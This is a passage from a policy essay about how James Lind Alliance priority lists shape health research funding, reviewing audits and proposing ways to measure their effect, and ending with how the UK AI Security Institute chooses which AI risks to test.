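The programmes treat the lists differently. Research for Patient Benefit accepted proposals on any JLA priority but particularly welcomed those on digital technology in mental health care. Health Technology Assessment was more selective in a call on palliative and end of life care, listed in Edinburgh Neuroscience's *NIHR James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships (rolling call)*. The charity Marie Curie had led an update of the JLA priorities for this area in 2025. NIHR had already highlighted the top priority, care for people with dementia, in an earlier call. This time it selected the priorities ranked third, fifth, seventh and tenth, which concern dying well at home, people with several health conditions, and people who live alone or are isolated. It also suggested treatments and services to evaluate, such as hospice care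 at home. NIHR staff or advisers therefore made a further choice after the partnership ranked the priorities.

Addressing a JLA priority makes a proposal eligible, but it still has to fit the programme and, in the October 2025 round of Programme Grants, a theme. According to Health and Care Research Wales' *Programme Grants for Applied Research* (2025), that round was for research led or co-led by methodologists or by health professionals other than doctors and dentists. A team led only by doctors could not have applied, even if patients had ranked its question first.

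Applicants then have to make much the same case as everyone else. For Research for Patient Benefit, they must identify a gap in the evidence, show how and when the study could benefit patients, and demonstrate value for money. NIHR will fund new primary research there only if a review of existing evidence has informed it. The committee also wants novel approaches and is unlikely to support research it considers only a small advance on current practice. This could count against some JLA questions, because patients may care a lot about a modest improvement to an ordinary service.

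A parallel call covers research recommendations in guidance from NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the NHS. NICE reports that NIHR had received 80 applications and commissioned 16 studies worth £29 million, or one study for every five applications. Some applications may still have been under review, and the rate for JLA calls could differ, but a question on an official list still seems far from guaranteed funding.

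### Improving a project and choosing the agenda

Most of NIHR's requirements apply to a project whose question the researchers have already chosen. For example, a team that builds phone apps might want to test one that reminds people with asthma to use their inhalers. When consulted, patients might ask for fewer notifications but say they would much rather know why they wake up breathless. The team could reduce the notifications and measure sleep as well, but it would be unlikely to abandon the app to study breathlessness, which would take different expertise. The application could meet every requirement for involvement, and NIHR could fund a better study of a question that patients had not put first.

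The public can help shape the research question if involvement begins early enough. Research for Patient Benefit particularly encourages projects that researchers conceive with service users, and the inclusion condition also covers the research question. Even so, each team considers only the questions it could study itself. Public committee members have some influence over the agenda because they compare projects from different teams, but they can choose only among the proposals researchers submit.

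In a JLA call, researchers compete to answer a question that has already been chosen. NIHR also specifies the topic or question in its other commissioned calls. In August 2026, for example, the University of Worcester listed an NIHR call for research on how measures that affect indoor air quality influence health and health inequalities. An AI safety institute that copied only the rules for individual projects might get better tests of persuasion without giving the public a say in which risks it tests. To give the public that say, it would need some equivalent of the JLA list and a commitment to commission tests from it.

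When NIHR commissions research, the public does not necessarily set the priorities. For NIHR's *Early action and prevention within Health and Social Care Services* (2025), the stakeholders whose priorities counted included the health department, the NHS and local government as well as patients and the public. Dementia Researcher's *Research for Patient Benefit* (2026) notes that applicants to that programme's March 2026 call had to address the health department's priorities. NIHR also prioritises applications that respond to its themed calls, and in August 2026 the theme was the health and care workforce. Its JLA calls for social care and for Research for Patient Benefit invite applications but do not promise them similar priority.

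## Do patients want different research from what is done?

Involving patients can change a research agenda only if they would choose different questions than researchers do. Several teams have compared the two groups' priorities and generally found that researchers test drugs more often than patients and clinicians ask them to. The size of the difference is less clear, and so is whether patients and clinicians want the same things.

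### Osteoarthritis of the knee

A comparison of existing and desired research on osteoarthritis of the knee, a chronic and often painful joint disease, helped inspire the James Lind Alliance (JLA). In *Relation between agendas of the research community and the research consumer*, Tallon, Chard and Dieppe (2000) searched for published and unpublished studies of treatments, then used focus groups and a postal survey to ask the people who use such research what they wanted studied. Drugs accounted for 550 of the studies (59%) and surgery for 238 (26%). Of 67 survey respondents, 24 (36%) ranked knee replacement as the highest priority for research, and 14 (21%) chose education and advice.

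In a letter to the *BMJ*, *Consumer involvement in research is essential* (2000), the same three researchers compared the treatments patients used with those scientists had studied. Of 930 studies, only 3.5% were about physiotherapy and 6.5% about patient education. But among patients who answered survey questions about these treatments, 63% had tried physiotherapy and 53% had received some form of education about their condition.

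The mismatch is clearest for education, which a fifth of respondents put first but few researchers had studied. Surgery was less neglected, since a quarter of the studies were about it. The figures compare research that scientists had done with research that people wanted next. Someone may want the next study to be about education because there have already been so many drug trials, and still think those trials were worthwhile.

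### Comparing JLA priorities with registered trials

Crowe and colleagues tested whether the mismatch extended beyond one disease. They took the lists from the first 14 JLA partnerships, which finished between April 2007 and March 2013 and covered conditions including asthma, schizophrenia, tinnitus and pressure ulcers. Some partnerships had chosen more than ten questions, so the lists contained 149 priorities in total, which mentioned 126 treatments.

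For comparison, they drew random samples of 879 non-commercial and 803 commercial trials from the World Health Organization's international registry platform. The trials had to be recruiting in the United Kingdom and registered between 2003 and 2012. The table includes a correction from an erratum by Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015). The correction did not affect the figures for drugs.

| Type of treatment | JLA priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
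|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biologicals | 23 (18%) | 397 (37%) | 689 (86%) |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 29 (23%) | 332 (31%) | 89 (11%) |
| Education, psychological and physical therapies, exercise, diet, service delivery, social care and other | 74 (59%) | 340 (32%) | 20 (3%) |
| All treatments mentioned | 126 | 1,069 | 798 |

Drugs therefore made up twice as large a share of treatments in non-commercial trials as in the JLA priorities, and almost five times as large a share in commercial trials.

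Crowe and colleagues suggest that some questions may never occur to researchers. Stephen Holgate, who chaired a national group of respiratory researchers, said that without the asthma partnership nobody would have discovered how much support there was for studying breathing exercises. Drug trials are also usually easier to design and interpret. Researchers can compare a pill with an identical dummy pill, but there is no obvious dummy version of physiotherapy.

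### How much the comparison proves

Companies mostly test drugs, which they can sell. Public and charitable funders have more reason to follow patients' priorities, so non-commercial trials are the more important comparison. Drugs made up 37% of the treatments in those trials, compared with 18% of the treatments in the JLA lists.

That gap depends partly on how the questions were classified. Unlike a trial, a priority doesn't have to specify a treatment. Crowe and colleagues put questions that named no particular treatment, such as which treatments could reduce weight gain in schizophrenia, under "other", which is part of the bottom row of the table. The answer to such a question might well be a drug. If 24 of the 74 entries in that row were about drugs, the drug share of the priorities would rise to 37% and the gap with non-commercial trials would disappear. The gap with commercial trials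 is more secure, because even counting all 74 as drugs would raise the share only to 77%.

The conditions also differed, because the priorities came from 14 partnerships while the trials could concern any disease. There are probably fewer drugs to test for pressure ulcers than for cancer, so some of the gap may reflect which conditions happened to have partnerships.

Trial registries also miss some research. Crowe and colleagues acknowledge that studies other than trials may suit some JLA priorities better, so their method may have undercounted research on non-drug treatments. National Elf Service's *(Mis)alliances in treatment research priorities* considers this a critical limitation and suggests that a database of NIHR-funded studies might have included more of this research.

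*Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities*, a study of kidney disease, avoids some of these problems by keeping to one condition and looking beyond registries. It compared the ten priorities of patients on or nearing dialysis and their caregivers with research in leading medical and kidney journals, in registries of randomised trials, and among projects supported by major national funders. In all three sources, only about 20% of the research addressed any of the ten priorities, and four of them received virtually no attention.

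The right percentage is hard to judge, because a funder that studied only these ten questions would miss other important work on kidney disease. The four neglected priorities are therefore better evidence of a mismatch than the overall figure of 20%.

### Patients compared with clinicians

The comparison by Crowe and colleagues cannot show what patients alone would choose, because JLA lists include clinicians' priorities. Clinicians may also disagree with researchers. Crowe and colleagues report that in the knee study, rheumatologists, physiotherapists and GPs shared patients' lack of enthusiasm for drug trials.

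Readers can compare patients' priorities with clinicians' when a partnership publishes separate results for each group from its second survey. In *Identifying research priorities in breast cancer surgery*, Potter, Fairhurst and colleagues (2022) asked patients, carers and healthcare professionals to choose their top ten from 59 questions. The top ten for patients and carers shared only one question with the professionals' top ten, and the two groups' top twenties shared only seven. Patients and carers tended to choose questions about life after treatment and information for making decisions, while professionals focused on more immediate surgical issues.

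The two groups' top-ten and top-twenty lists overlapped about as much as lists picked at random would have. Two random top tens from the 59 questions would share 1.7 questions on average (10 × 10 ÷ 59), and two random top twenties would share 6.8.

The result was similar for surgery on pituitary adenomas, which are growths on a gland at the base of the brain. In *Identifying research priorities for pituitary adenoma surgery*, 155 people chose from 33 questions. The top ten for patients, caregivers and charity representatives shared three questions with the top ten for healthcare professionals, which is also what chance would produce. The patients' side favoured long-term outcomes, quality of life and communication, while professionals favoured better diagnosis and innovative techniques. Small surveys can exaggerate such disagreement, because a few votes may decide which questions reach the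 top ten. But the subjects each group favoured differed in a similar way in breast cancer surgery, so the contrast is less likely to be an accident. *Top 10 research priorities in colorectal cancer* reports that patients' and professionals' priorities also differed in a German-speaking partnership.

Combining the groups can hide these differences. Eleven patients and 11 professionals attended the breast cancer workshop, and organisers gave them the top eight questions from each of the two main groups, plus two from women at high risk of the disease. The final top ten included three of the professionals' four favourite questions but only one of the patients' four. The question that patients had ranked highest in the survey was not on the list, even though 49% of survey participants had chosen it.

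Workshop participants nevertheless considered the process fair. Potter and colleagues point out that hearing other perspectives at a workshop may reasonably change people's minds. Patients might also have deferred to surgeons on surgical questions. The rankings do not show whether patients were persuaded or deferred. Potter and colleagues recommend that researchers use the patients' own top twenty alongside the agreed list, which would preserve the patients' views in either case.

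Patients and professionals sometimes agree. In a survey of 110 people for *Pediatric Hospital Care Research Priorities Within a Regional Whole-of-Life Health Service*, both groups' top priority was reducing the trauma that health care can cause children. In *Cutting the research pie*, patients, carers and professionals divided up research effort on the psychological and social problems of adults with blood cancers. Their preferences were broadly compatible, although professionals gave more weight to evaluating psychological therapies, and patients gave more to identifying people at risk of distress.

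The choice of options may explain some of this agreement. Everyone in the blood cancer study divided effort only among psychological and social research topics, so clinicians could not favour surgical techniques over quality of life. The leading topics in the children's study likewise concerned how hospitals treat and communicate with families. Two groups may agree about research on patients' experience but disagree about how much of it to do compared with surgical research.

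### What people ask for across conditions

*Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*, a 2024 synthesis by Joanna Crocker and colleagues, covers 515 priorities that 51 British JLA partnerships published between 2016 and 2020. To count as an overarching theme, a subject generally had to appear in at least three partnerships and two areas of health. The team found 89 themes and subthemes and grouped them under seven headings. One priority could count under several.

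| Heading | Priorities (of 515) | Partnerships (of 51) |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment and management | 326 | 51 |
| Services and systems | 81 | 31 |
| Causes and prevention | 75 | 30 |
| Quality of life | 70 | 38 |
| Screening and diagnosis | 50 | 26 |
| Social influences and impacts | 41 | 25 |
| Caregivers and families | 33 | 22 |

Treatment was by far the most common concern. Eighteen partnerships produced 25 priorities about the benefits and risks of medicines, but there were also 39 about the benefits and risks of surgery, 33 about those of physical treatments and 21 about those of psychological and behavioural treatments. Fifty-one priorities, from 29 partnerships, were about helping people to manage their own conditions. Mental health came up in 21 partnerships that were not about mental health conditions.

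Patients, carers and others outside academia also helped with the analysis. The team began with the standard system that British funders use to classify health research, but three of the seven headings (quality of life, caregivers and families, and social influences and impacts) emerged only because these contributors took part. A funder that sorts its projects by the standard categories alone could therefore neglect these subjects without noticing.

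An international review supports the finding that drugs are a minor part of what people ask for. Levelink, Voigt-Barbarowicz and Brütt (2020), in *Priorities of patients, caregivers and health-care professionals for health research*, examined 331 priorities from 34 lists, half of them from JLA partnerships. Only 25 priorities concerned medication, which is 8% of the total and 17% of those about treatment, close to the 18% that Crowe and colleagues found. The two results are not fully independent, because at least four partnerships appear in both analyses. Levelink and colleagues also did not measure what researchers were studying, so their review cannot confirm a mismatch between these priorities and the research being done.

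Their review also suggests that the consultation method affects the priorities. The health-care system was a theme in 24% of the JLA lists, but in 82% of lists from methods such as focus groups and other kinds of workshop. The difference probably reflects the early JLA's focus on treatments. Anyone asking the public which AI risks to test would face the same problem, since people asked about dangerous capabilities may never mention a chatbot's effect on their children.

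In *Priorities for Health and Care Research*, Crocker, Ogden and Moore (2023) compared JLA priorities with British spending on health research, classifying both in the same way, and found a stark contrast. Some of the most common subjects and types of research in the JLA lists received relatively little money. Crocker and colleagues conclude that the partnerships are focusing on unmet needs.

This comparison avoids the limits of trial registries, but the number of questions about a subject is an imperfect guide to how much money it deserves. Laboratory research may cost far more than a study of how clinics arrange appointments. The number of questions also depends on how many organisations start partnerships on the subject. Seven of the 51 partnerships in the 2024 synthesis concerned muscles, bones and joints, and they produced almost all the priorities in that category. Patients may also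 value basic biology without thinking to ask a question about it.

### Who proposes the research

Differences in how research is funded may also explain the mismatch. Some funders mostly choose among researchers' own proposals, while others commission research on specific subjects, as NIHR does in its JLA calls.

*Descriptive survey of non-commercial randomised controlled trials in the United Kingdom, 1980-2002* (Chalmers, Rounding and Lock, 2003) compared 1,464 trials by source of funding. The NHS and health departments funded 770, medical research charities 371 and the Medical Research Council 323. The council and the charities mostly responded to researchers' proposals, whereas the NHS programmes commissioned studies in neglected areas.

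NHS-funded trials covered a wider range of health problems and treatments than those supported by the council and charities, and included many more studies of education, psychological therapy, social care and the organisation of services. The council and charities mostly supported drug trials, and cancer was the most common subject.

Commissioning probably contributed to this difference, but the funders also had different purposes. The NHS runs health services, so it has an interest in how to organise them. Several wealthy charities exist to fight cancer, and the Medical Research Council had a separate budget for cancer trials until the late 1990s. A fairer test of commissioning's effect would compare commissioned and researcher-proposed trials from the same funder.

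A high proportion of drug trials also doesn't necessarily mean that a funder is ignoring patients. Chalmers and colleagues note that some of the council's most important trials measured how drugs affected outcomes that mattered to patients but that companies had not studied. Companies also had little interest in testing cheap drugs such as aspirin against the alternatives.

The NHS achieved its wider range of trials without JLA lists, since it commissioned most of them before the JLA existed. A funder can therefore broaden its agenda without a public ranking by choosing subjects itself. Similarly, an AI safety institute that tests only what its own researchers propose may miss subjects that a deliberate search for gaps would find. Such a search needs lasting support. Of the 615 trials that the NHS research programme or the Department of Health funded between 1991 and 2002, 84% came from programmes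 that stopped commissioning trials between 1999 and 2002.

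## Did public involvement change which questions were studied?

Nobody has measured how far the JLA's lists as a whole have changed research. It is easy to show that a partnership published its priorities, harder to show that funders later paid for matching studies, and much harder to show that those studies would not have happened without the list. Most of the evidence is about whether funders paid for matching studies.

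Studies can match a priority list by coincidence. The dialysis study, *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities*, compared a Canadian top ten with research from 2010 to 2013. Scientists must have planned most of that research before the list existed, yet about a fifth of the research addressed one of the ten priorities, and the proportion stayed about the same over the four years. If an audit found a similar rate five years after a list came out, the list might have changed nothing.

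### What became of the lists

For *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (2020), Kristina Staley and colleagues interviewed 20 people who between them knew 25 partnerships. Thirteen had led a partnership, three were patients who had attended a workshop, and four (three researchers and a funder) had used the priorities to develop research proposals. Staley and Sally Crowe did the interviews in spring 2019. Both had worked for JLA partnerships and Crowe had helped set up the JLA, so they had some reason to hope that the partnerships worked.

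Staley and Crowe heard of no researcher who had changed plans to take up a priority or dropped a subject because it was not on a list. Researchers tended to cite a top ten to strengthen the case for a study they already wanted to do. The full report, *More than a Top 10* (Staley and Crowe, 2019), warns that funders may also use the lists to justify existing plans.

This is weak evidence that lists have no effect, because the team spoke to so few researchers. Some interviewees also said that a priority had given them the confidence to keep applying for a grant. If they would otherwise have given up, any resulting study is an effect of the list, even though the researcher had the idea first. A committee could also fund a proposal because of a list when it would otherwise have turned the proposal down. Either way, the list would have changed which studies took place without changing what researchers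 wanted to study.

Some interviewees worried that researchers would claim a favourite project fitted a broadly worded priority when it barely did. Charities that fund research assumed that the patients and carers who review applications would notice, but were unsure how these reviewers checked such claims.

Lists did better when an organisation took responsibility for them. One interviewee had led partnerships on both eczema and cellulitis, a skin infection. The Eczema Society backed the eczema partnership, but no charity existed for cellulitis, and too few people were willing to keep promoting its list. Charities that fund research could also write the priorities into their strategies or pay for studies directly. One charity's trustees began asking for progress reports on the ten questions.

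Many partnerships had planned how to publicise their top ten but not how to get anyone to act on it. By the time they published, their money had run out and their steering groups were often exhausted. Inviting funders to meetings was not enough to influence their decisions. The funders interviewed said the lists were one of many considerations, along with their remit, scientific and policy priorities, and the money available. Working with funders after publication seemed to help more. For example, Parkinson's UK developed a joint call for research with Marie Curie and other charities whose lists included questions about incontinence. But in a presentation also called *More than a Top 10*, Staley and Crowe cite the follow-up to that collaboration as an example of work that lacked dedicated resources.

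Funding did not always lead to research either. Some funding calls based on a top ten list of priorities attracted few good proposals, and charities concluded that too few researchers had the skills or the interest. The MS Society responded by helping research groups plan a clinical trial, which an American charity eventually funded.

None of the charities in the study had decided to fund only JLA priorities. One university-based partnership leader argued that some basic science questions would never come up in a partnership but could be essential to medical progress. If so, a funder should not try to match its spending perfectly to the JLA lists.

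### Turning a topic into a study

Many priorities are too broad to study as they stand. Someone has to find out which questions within the topic remain unanswered, narrow one of them into a focused question, and design a project to answer it. Many partnerships in the Staley study held workshops with researchers to do this. Several included clinicians, but few included patients or carers, who might have noticed when a question's meaning changed.

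The partnership on the mental health of children and young people asked how parenting styles affect the results of treatment. When its leader discussed this question with funders, they seemed to think it was about how parents' own mental health problems affect their children, which researchers had already studied a good deal. A study of that subject could have looked like a response to the partnership's list without answering the question on it.

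Another funder wrote a call for proposals based on a priority without consulting anyone from the partnership. According to the partnership's leader, the call was so poorly worded that nobody could design a study to fit it, and the money went unspent.

Parents caught a similar problem after the childhood disability partnership gave priority to managing continence. In its call for research, NIHR requested a survey of current NHS practice. Parents helping researchers to apply pointed out that such a survey would miss whatever families were doing for themselves. The team added families' own practices to its application, which NIHR funded, and two of the parents became co-investigators. The parents' contribution is easier to trace than the effect of most top tens, because the call shows what the study would have left out. They changed the scope of a study on a topic already on the list.

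### Asthma and Lyme disease

One of the strongest claims that public involvement changed what was studied concerns the asthma partnership, which published its list of priorities in 2010. Stephen Holgate said the partnership revealed the support for studying breathing exercises, and Crowe and colleagues report that a randomised trial of the exercises received funding "as a result".

Holgate was in a good position to know what respiratory researchers had been considering, so this example is more convincing than a study that merely fits a priority. But his remark is about support for the subject, and somebody may already have wanted to run the trial. Crowe and colleagues also include people who founded or advised the JLA. The trial team's earlier grant applications and the funding committee's records would help to settle the matter. If a committee had rejected a similar trial before 2010 and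 then cited the list when it accepted this one, that would be strong evidence that the list made a difference.

The partnership on Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection, had a very different outcome. Seven years later, no UK research had addressed its priorities, although other countries had shown some interest. Doctors and patients disagree about the origin and treatment of the chronic form of the illness. Lyme Disease Action, the patient organisation that led the partnership, could not recruit any clinical researchers to the steering group. Its leader told the Staley team that some clinical researchers seemed to feel the partnership "shouldn't even be happening".

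The list led to no additional British research in those seven years, since no studies matched its questions. This shows that the JLA process could not make researchers take up the questions, not that the questions were poor. A prominent researcher welcomed the asthma partnership's findings, while the Lyme partnership could not get researchers to take part.

A dispute about a condition does not always stop research on it. Staley and Crowe list autism among the areas where contested priorities had no impact, but also among those where a lead organisation funded projects from the top ten. They found that researchers were more responsive in small, close communities that wanted recognition, as in stillbirth research. These patterns are plausible, but the sample was chosen for its variety, so it cannot be used to estimate how often each kind of partnership succeeds.

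### Audits of funded priorities

The Staley study (2020) reported no known formal audit of how many top-ten topics had received research funding. Participants at a 2015 symposium on evaluating the JLA discussed its effect on research culture and funding. Crowe (2015), summarising the symposium in *Learning from JLA Evaluations*, concluded that there had been "mixed success".

Individual partnerships had kept some records. The one on mild to moderate hearing loss counted nine projects that addressed its priorities, including fellowships, reviews of existing research and a feasibility study. Funders sometimes claim a direct connection. *Research Priorities*, a web page about social care priorities, repeats a statement from the JLA's website that an NIHR programme funded two studies as a result of the dementia partnership. Neither example includes an estimate of what would have happened without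 the partnerships.

Researchers have since done audits for several conditions, but there still seems to be no audit of the JLA as a whole. NIHR also does not appear to publish its total spending on JLA questions, although it has standing calls for research on them. Such a total would need careful reading, because one clinical trial can cost more than several useful smaller studies.

The largest recent audit of a single area covers children's cancer. For *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance*, Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026) collected details of 452 studies, worth almost £113 million, from 30 funders. They matched each study against the 23 questions that had reached the partnership's final workshop. The table shows some of the results. Its rows overlap because a study can count towards several questions.

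| Priority | Subject | Matching studies | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Effective and kinder treatments | 365 | £94.2 million |
| 2 | Causes and prevention | 73 | £16.6 million |
| 5 | Relapse | 44 | £9.6 million |
| 6 | A better experience in hospital | 0 | £0 |
| 9 | Treatment closer to home | 3 | £0.2 million |
| 10 | Chronic fatigue, fibromyalgia and chronic pain | 8 | £2.0 million |
| 11 | Emotional support | 3 | £0.4 million |
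| 12 | Side effects of treatment | 16 | £5.3 million |

Nine of the top ten questions had at least one matching study, but so did nine of the 13 questions that missed the top ten. A match alone therefore does not show that the ranking influenced research. The list was also so broad that all 452 studies matched something on it. For example, almost any work towards a new cancer drug could count as a search for more effective and kinder treatments, and 85% of the studies under that heading were pre-clinical, meaning they had not yet reached patients.

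Bish and colleagues also included studies that were designed too early to be a response to the list. They counted grants from January 2020 to July 2025, but in 2020 the partnership was only beginning to ask people for questions.

The audit is more informative about gaps, which the team set out to find. Five questions had no matching studies, including how to make hospital a better experience for children. Children had ranked that question first in their own workshop, and it came sixth in the final list. Their involvement may have helped it reach the list, but none of the funders in the audit had paid for a study of it. The audit may have missed a few small projects, since 17 of the 63 funders that the team contacted declined or did not reply, and it left out core funding for research centres.

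Bish and colleagues also describe a meeting where 16 funding organisations discussed the priorities. The funders thought they were supporting largely the same things they thought they should support. The team wondered whether each funder assumed that someone else was paying for the rest. The funders agreed on the audit as the action to take, so the list at least led them to look for the gaps.

#### Palliative care before and after its list

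Palliative care is unusual because researchers have measured the work that was under way before its list of priorities could have affected it. In January 2015, a partnership led by the charity Marie Curie ranked first the question of how to provide care outside working hours, so that people avoid crises and can stay where they want to be. In *Current palliative care research neglects out of hours care*, Todd Fordham, Best and colleagues searched 14,934 grants that were active in 2014. Only four, worth £516,924 in total, addressed the question directly.

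Marie Curie and NIHR then invited proposals on the partnership's questions. *Setting research priorities for palliative and end-of-life care* (Hudson, Ashcroft and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top question had since received £1.6 million through 11 grants. The data come from *Addressing the Palliative and End of Life Care Research Priorities of Patients* (Crooks and Best, 2023) and cover grants that started between January 2015 and October 2022.

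The totals of four and 11 grants are not directly comparable, because the four were all active in one year, 2014, while the 11 began over almost eight years. If we assume that each of the 11 lasted three years, on average about four would have been active at any time (11 × 3 ÷ 7.8 = 4.2), about as many as in 2014. These totals therefore do not show that research on the question grew much after patients, carers and clinicians ranked it first.

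Funding also did not follow the ranking closely. According to Bish and colleagues, the top question ranked ninth among the 11 leading priorities for direct funding, but Hudson and colleagues report that all the leading priorities received some funding. Palliative care had very little money to distribute, as it received 0.23% of British health research funding in 2022.

When Marie Curie and its partners repeated the exercise, care outside working hours came ninth. They checked the evidence and found that systematic reviews had fully answered none of the 83 questions from 2015 and partly answered 20. This is a demanding test, because reviews take years to include new studies and some of the questions were very broad. Still, the results suggest that a funded priority can remain a priority for a decade.

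#### Other audits

Earlier audits that Bish and colleagues summarise found a similar pattern. Research on palliative care and on myalgic encephalomyelitis (ME), or chronic fatigue syndrome, partly matched the JLA lists, but there was only limited evidence that it reflected them overall. In type 1 diabetes, researchers found no funding focused on the psychological and social effects of living with the disease.

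Some patients' questions in the type 1 diabetes partnership never reached a vote. According to Crowe's summary, Rosamund Snow and Joanna Crocker re-examined the original survey answers and reported at the 2015 symposium that the partnership had been more likely to rule suggestions out of scope when they came from patients and carers than when they came from professionals. An audit that starts from the published list cannot detect these exclusions. Snow and Crocker recommended involving patients and carers in the early decisions about scope.

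### Lists made without patients, and research in other countries

Researchers can also set priorities themselves. In 2015 a network of specialists in children's emergency medicine, Paediatric Emergency Research in the United Kingdom and Ireland (PERUKI), published priorities drawn from 60 questions suggested by its members. No patients or families took part. According to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*, studies at several hospitals have since addressed most of the priorities and helped update national guidelines.

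This appears to be a better record than that of the JLA lists on children's cancer or palliative care. One likely reason is that the people who chose the questions were also going to do the research. They probably chose questions they knew how to study, and may have been planning some of the studies already. PERUKI's success is therefore little evidence of how useful its questions were to families, and the network has since turned to the JLA method to involve them. It does suggest that a list is more likely to lead to research if the people who will do the research feel that the list is theirs. An AI safety institute that agreed priorities with the public and then ran the tests itself would have that advantage.

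International comparisons are less helpful. Among the funded projects in the dialysis study, those addressing the Canadian top ten received 22% of the money in Canada, 21% in the United States, 33% in Australia and 26% in the United Kingdom. The Australian figure rests on only nine projects, and the British one on 23. The American figure is also too early to show much about the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), a funder created in 2010 to support research on what matters to patients. As with the JLA, judging PCORI's effect would require comparing what it funded with what would have received money without patients' involvement.

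### Estimating the additional effect

Researchers could estimate what funders would have done without a list by looking at the questions that narrowly missed the top ten. Staley and Crowe note that a shortlist typically contains another 10 to 15 such questions. The JLA concedes that the difference between tenth and eleventh place means little, so questions just above and just below the cutoff should be about equally important and equally easy to study. If those above it later attract more research, being in the top ten is a plausible reason.

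Suppose researchers took 40 partnerships and compared the questions ranked eighth to tenth with those ranked 11th to 13th, giving 120 questions in each group. For each question, they would check whether at least one new study directly addressed it in the five years before the list came out, and again in the five years after.

| Invented figures | Ranked 8th to 10th | Ranked 11th to 13th |
|---|---|---|
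| Questions | 120 | 120 |
| Questions with a new study in the five years before | 14 (12%) | 14 (12%) |
| Questions with a new study in the five years after | 30 (25%) | 18 (15%) |

An ordinary audit would report that 30 of the 120 top-ten questions were studied. Because 18 of the near misses were also studied, about 18 of the 30 would probably have been studied anyway. The estimated effect is therefore 12 additional questions studied, or 10 percentage points.

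The figures from before publication show that the groups were alike. If instead 17 of the higher-ranked questions had already been studied, compared with 14 of the others, the higher-ranked group would have had a head start of three. Subtracting that would have reduced the estimate from 12 to nine.

With 40 partnerships and these percentages, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about zero to 20 percentage points, so the data would be compatible with almost no effect or a large one. If 200 partnerships produced the same percentages, the interval would narrow to roughly 5.5 to 14.5 points. Both calculations treat the questions as independent, which is not quite true of questions from the same partnership. A single audit, however thorough, has too few questions near the line to estimate the difference reliably.

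In the children's cancer data, the questions ranked ninth and tenth had three and eight matching studies, while those numbered 11 and 12 had three and 16. The two that missed the top ten also received more money, £5.7 million compared with £2.2 million. Two questions on each side are too few to show that a place in the top ten discourages research, because they cannot balance out differences between topics. Side effects of treatment, the subject of question 12, is a large field that scientists would study with or without a list. The count also includes studies that began before the list.

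#### What could distort the estimate

The comparison could overstate the benefit if funders merely moved money from questions just below the line to questions just above it. Suppose that, without any lists, 24 questions in each invented group would have received a study, and that the lists raised the higher group to 30 and lowered the other to 18. The gap would still be 12, but only six more questions in the higher group would have received a study, and the total would have stayed at 48. That would be an improvement only if the questions that gained a study were more important than those that lost one, and they probably were not, because both groups were so close to the line.

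It could also understate the benefit, because funders sometimes act on questions outside the top ten. In the new palliative care partnership, people with experience of serious illness or bereavement persuaded the organisers to promote all 24 shortlisted questions because they were concerned about subjects such as pain relief, which had come first in the second survey but 22nd at the workshop. Marie Curie (2026) then based a call for research partly on the question ranked 21st, about care in the community. If that call produces studies, the list will have helped a question outside the top ten, and the gap between the top ten and the other questions will shrink.

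Researchers would have to match studies to questions without knowing the rankings, or they might be more generous in counting studies as matches for top-ten questions. They would also need to record how broad each question is, since more studies will match a broad one. The result would apply only to questions ranked near the top-ten cutoff. A question ranked first may benefit much more than one ranked tenth, because it gets the headlines and the attention of funders.

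A different check would be whether research on the top 11 palliative care questions grew faster than research on the other 72. Some of the data already exist, because Marie Curie (2017) compared research in 2014 with all 83 of the original questions. The later data from Crooks and Best include only grants that matched the top 11, so the check would require extending that count to all 83 and using the same definitions in both periods.

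A funder could get a clearer answer by running an experiment. It could take the questions ranked eighth to 13th in several partnerships, draw lots to decide which to include in its next call for research, and compare how much research the included and excluded questions then received. Nobody would lose a strong claim to funding, because the rankings barely separate these questions. The experiment would measure the effect of a call for research, which is probably greater than the effect of publishing a list alone.

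None of these comparisons isolates what the public contributed, because a top ten written entirely by doctors might attract just as many new studies. Organisers could test this by asking clinicians alone to rank the same shortlist. Patients and carers would have helped to choose any question that reached the agreed top ten but not the clinicians' top ten, and researchers could estimate how many additional studies those questions received. Partnerships that already publish patients' and clinicians' votes separately could make a rough version of this comparison with their existing lists.

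## Who decides what AI safety institutes test?

Specialists and government officials decide most of what AI safety institutes test. The public can influence those decisions indirectly, for example by answering an institute's surveys or sending evidence to Parliament. But neither Britain nor the United States seems to have an equivalent of the James Lind Alliance for AI risks. The British institute, AISI, has publicly explained how it selects subjects, while the American government has disclosed much less about its own testing.

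### How AISI selects risks

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* dates from May 2025, and the institute's website still linked to it at the start of December 2026. AISI lists three factors among those it considers when it sets priorities:

- whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security
- whether the most advanced AI makes the risk particularly serious
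- whether a research organisation with government backing is best placed to deliver solutions

It currently works on six kinds of risk.

| Risk domain | The danger | Partners and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | People use AI to attack computer systems | The National Cyber Security Centre and other security experts |
| Dual-use science | People misuse AI that is highly capable at scientific tasks | Details withheld |
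| Criminal misuse | People use AI to commit a range of crimes | The Home Office, law enforcement and national security bodies |
| Autonomous systems | AI escalates out of control or causes harm without meaningful human oversight | AI companies and researchers |
| Societal resilience | Widespread use of AI disrupts the economy and society | Data on AI use, interviews, case studies and field observations |
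| Human influence | AI manipulates, persuades or deceives people | Laboratory studies with volunteers, and surveys |

The partners matter because AISI often decides how AI might cause harm before it writes a test. For cyber misuse, it works with security experts to identify dangerous scenarios, determines which abilities an AI system would need to cause them, and then builds tests for those abilities.

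AISI's work on crime also depends on an early choice of which crimes to test. AISI worked with other parts of government to write requests for help with selected crimes, such as embezzling money without alerting a company's auditors. It then measured how often AI systems gave substantial help. Someone who had lost their savings to a romance scam might have suggested different crimes, without needing to know how to write the test or grade the answers.

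AISI may change its list of domains as it gathers input "from across governments, society and national security". Within each domain, it may add research topics "through consultation with subject matter experts and informed by government priorities". "Society" could include the public, but AISI describes no procedure for asking them. It also doesn't explain how it weighs the three factors, so readers can't tell why it left a particular risk off the list. JLA partnerships, by contrast, publish a spreadsheet that links each question to the survey answers behind it.

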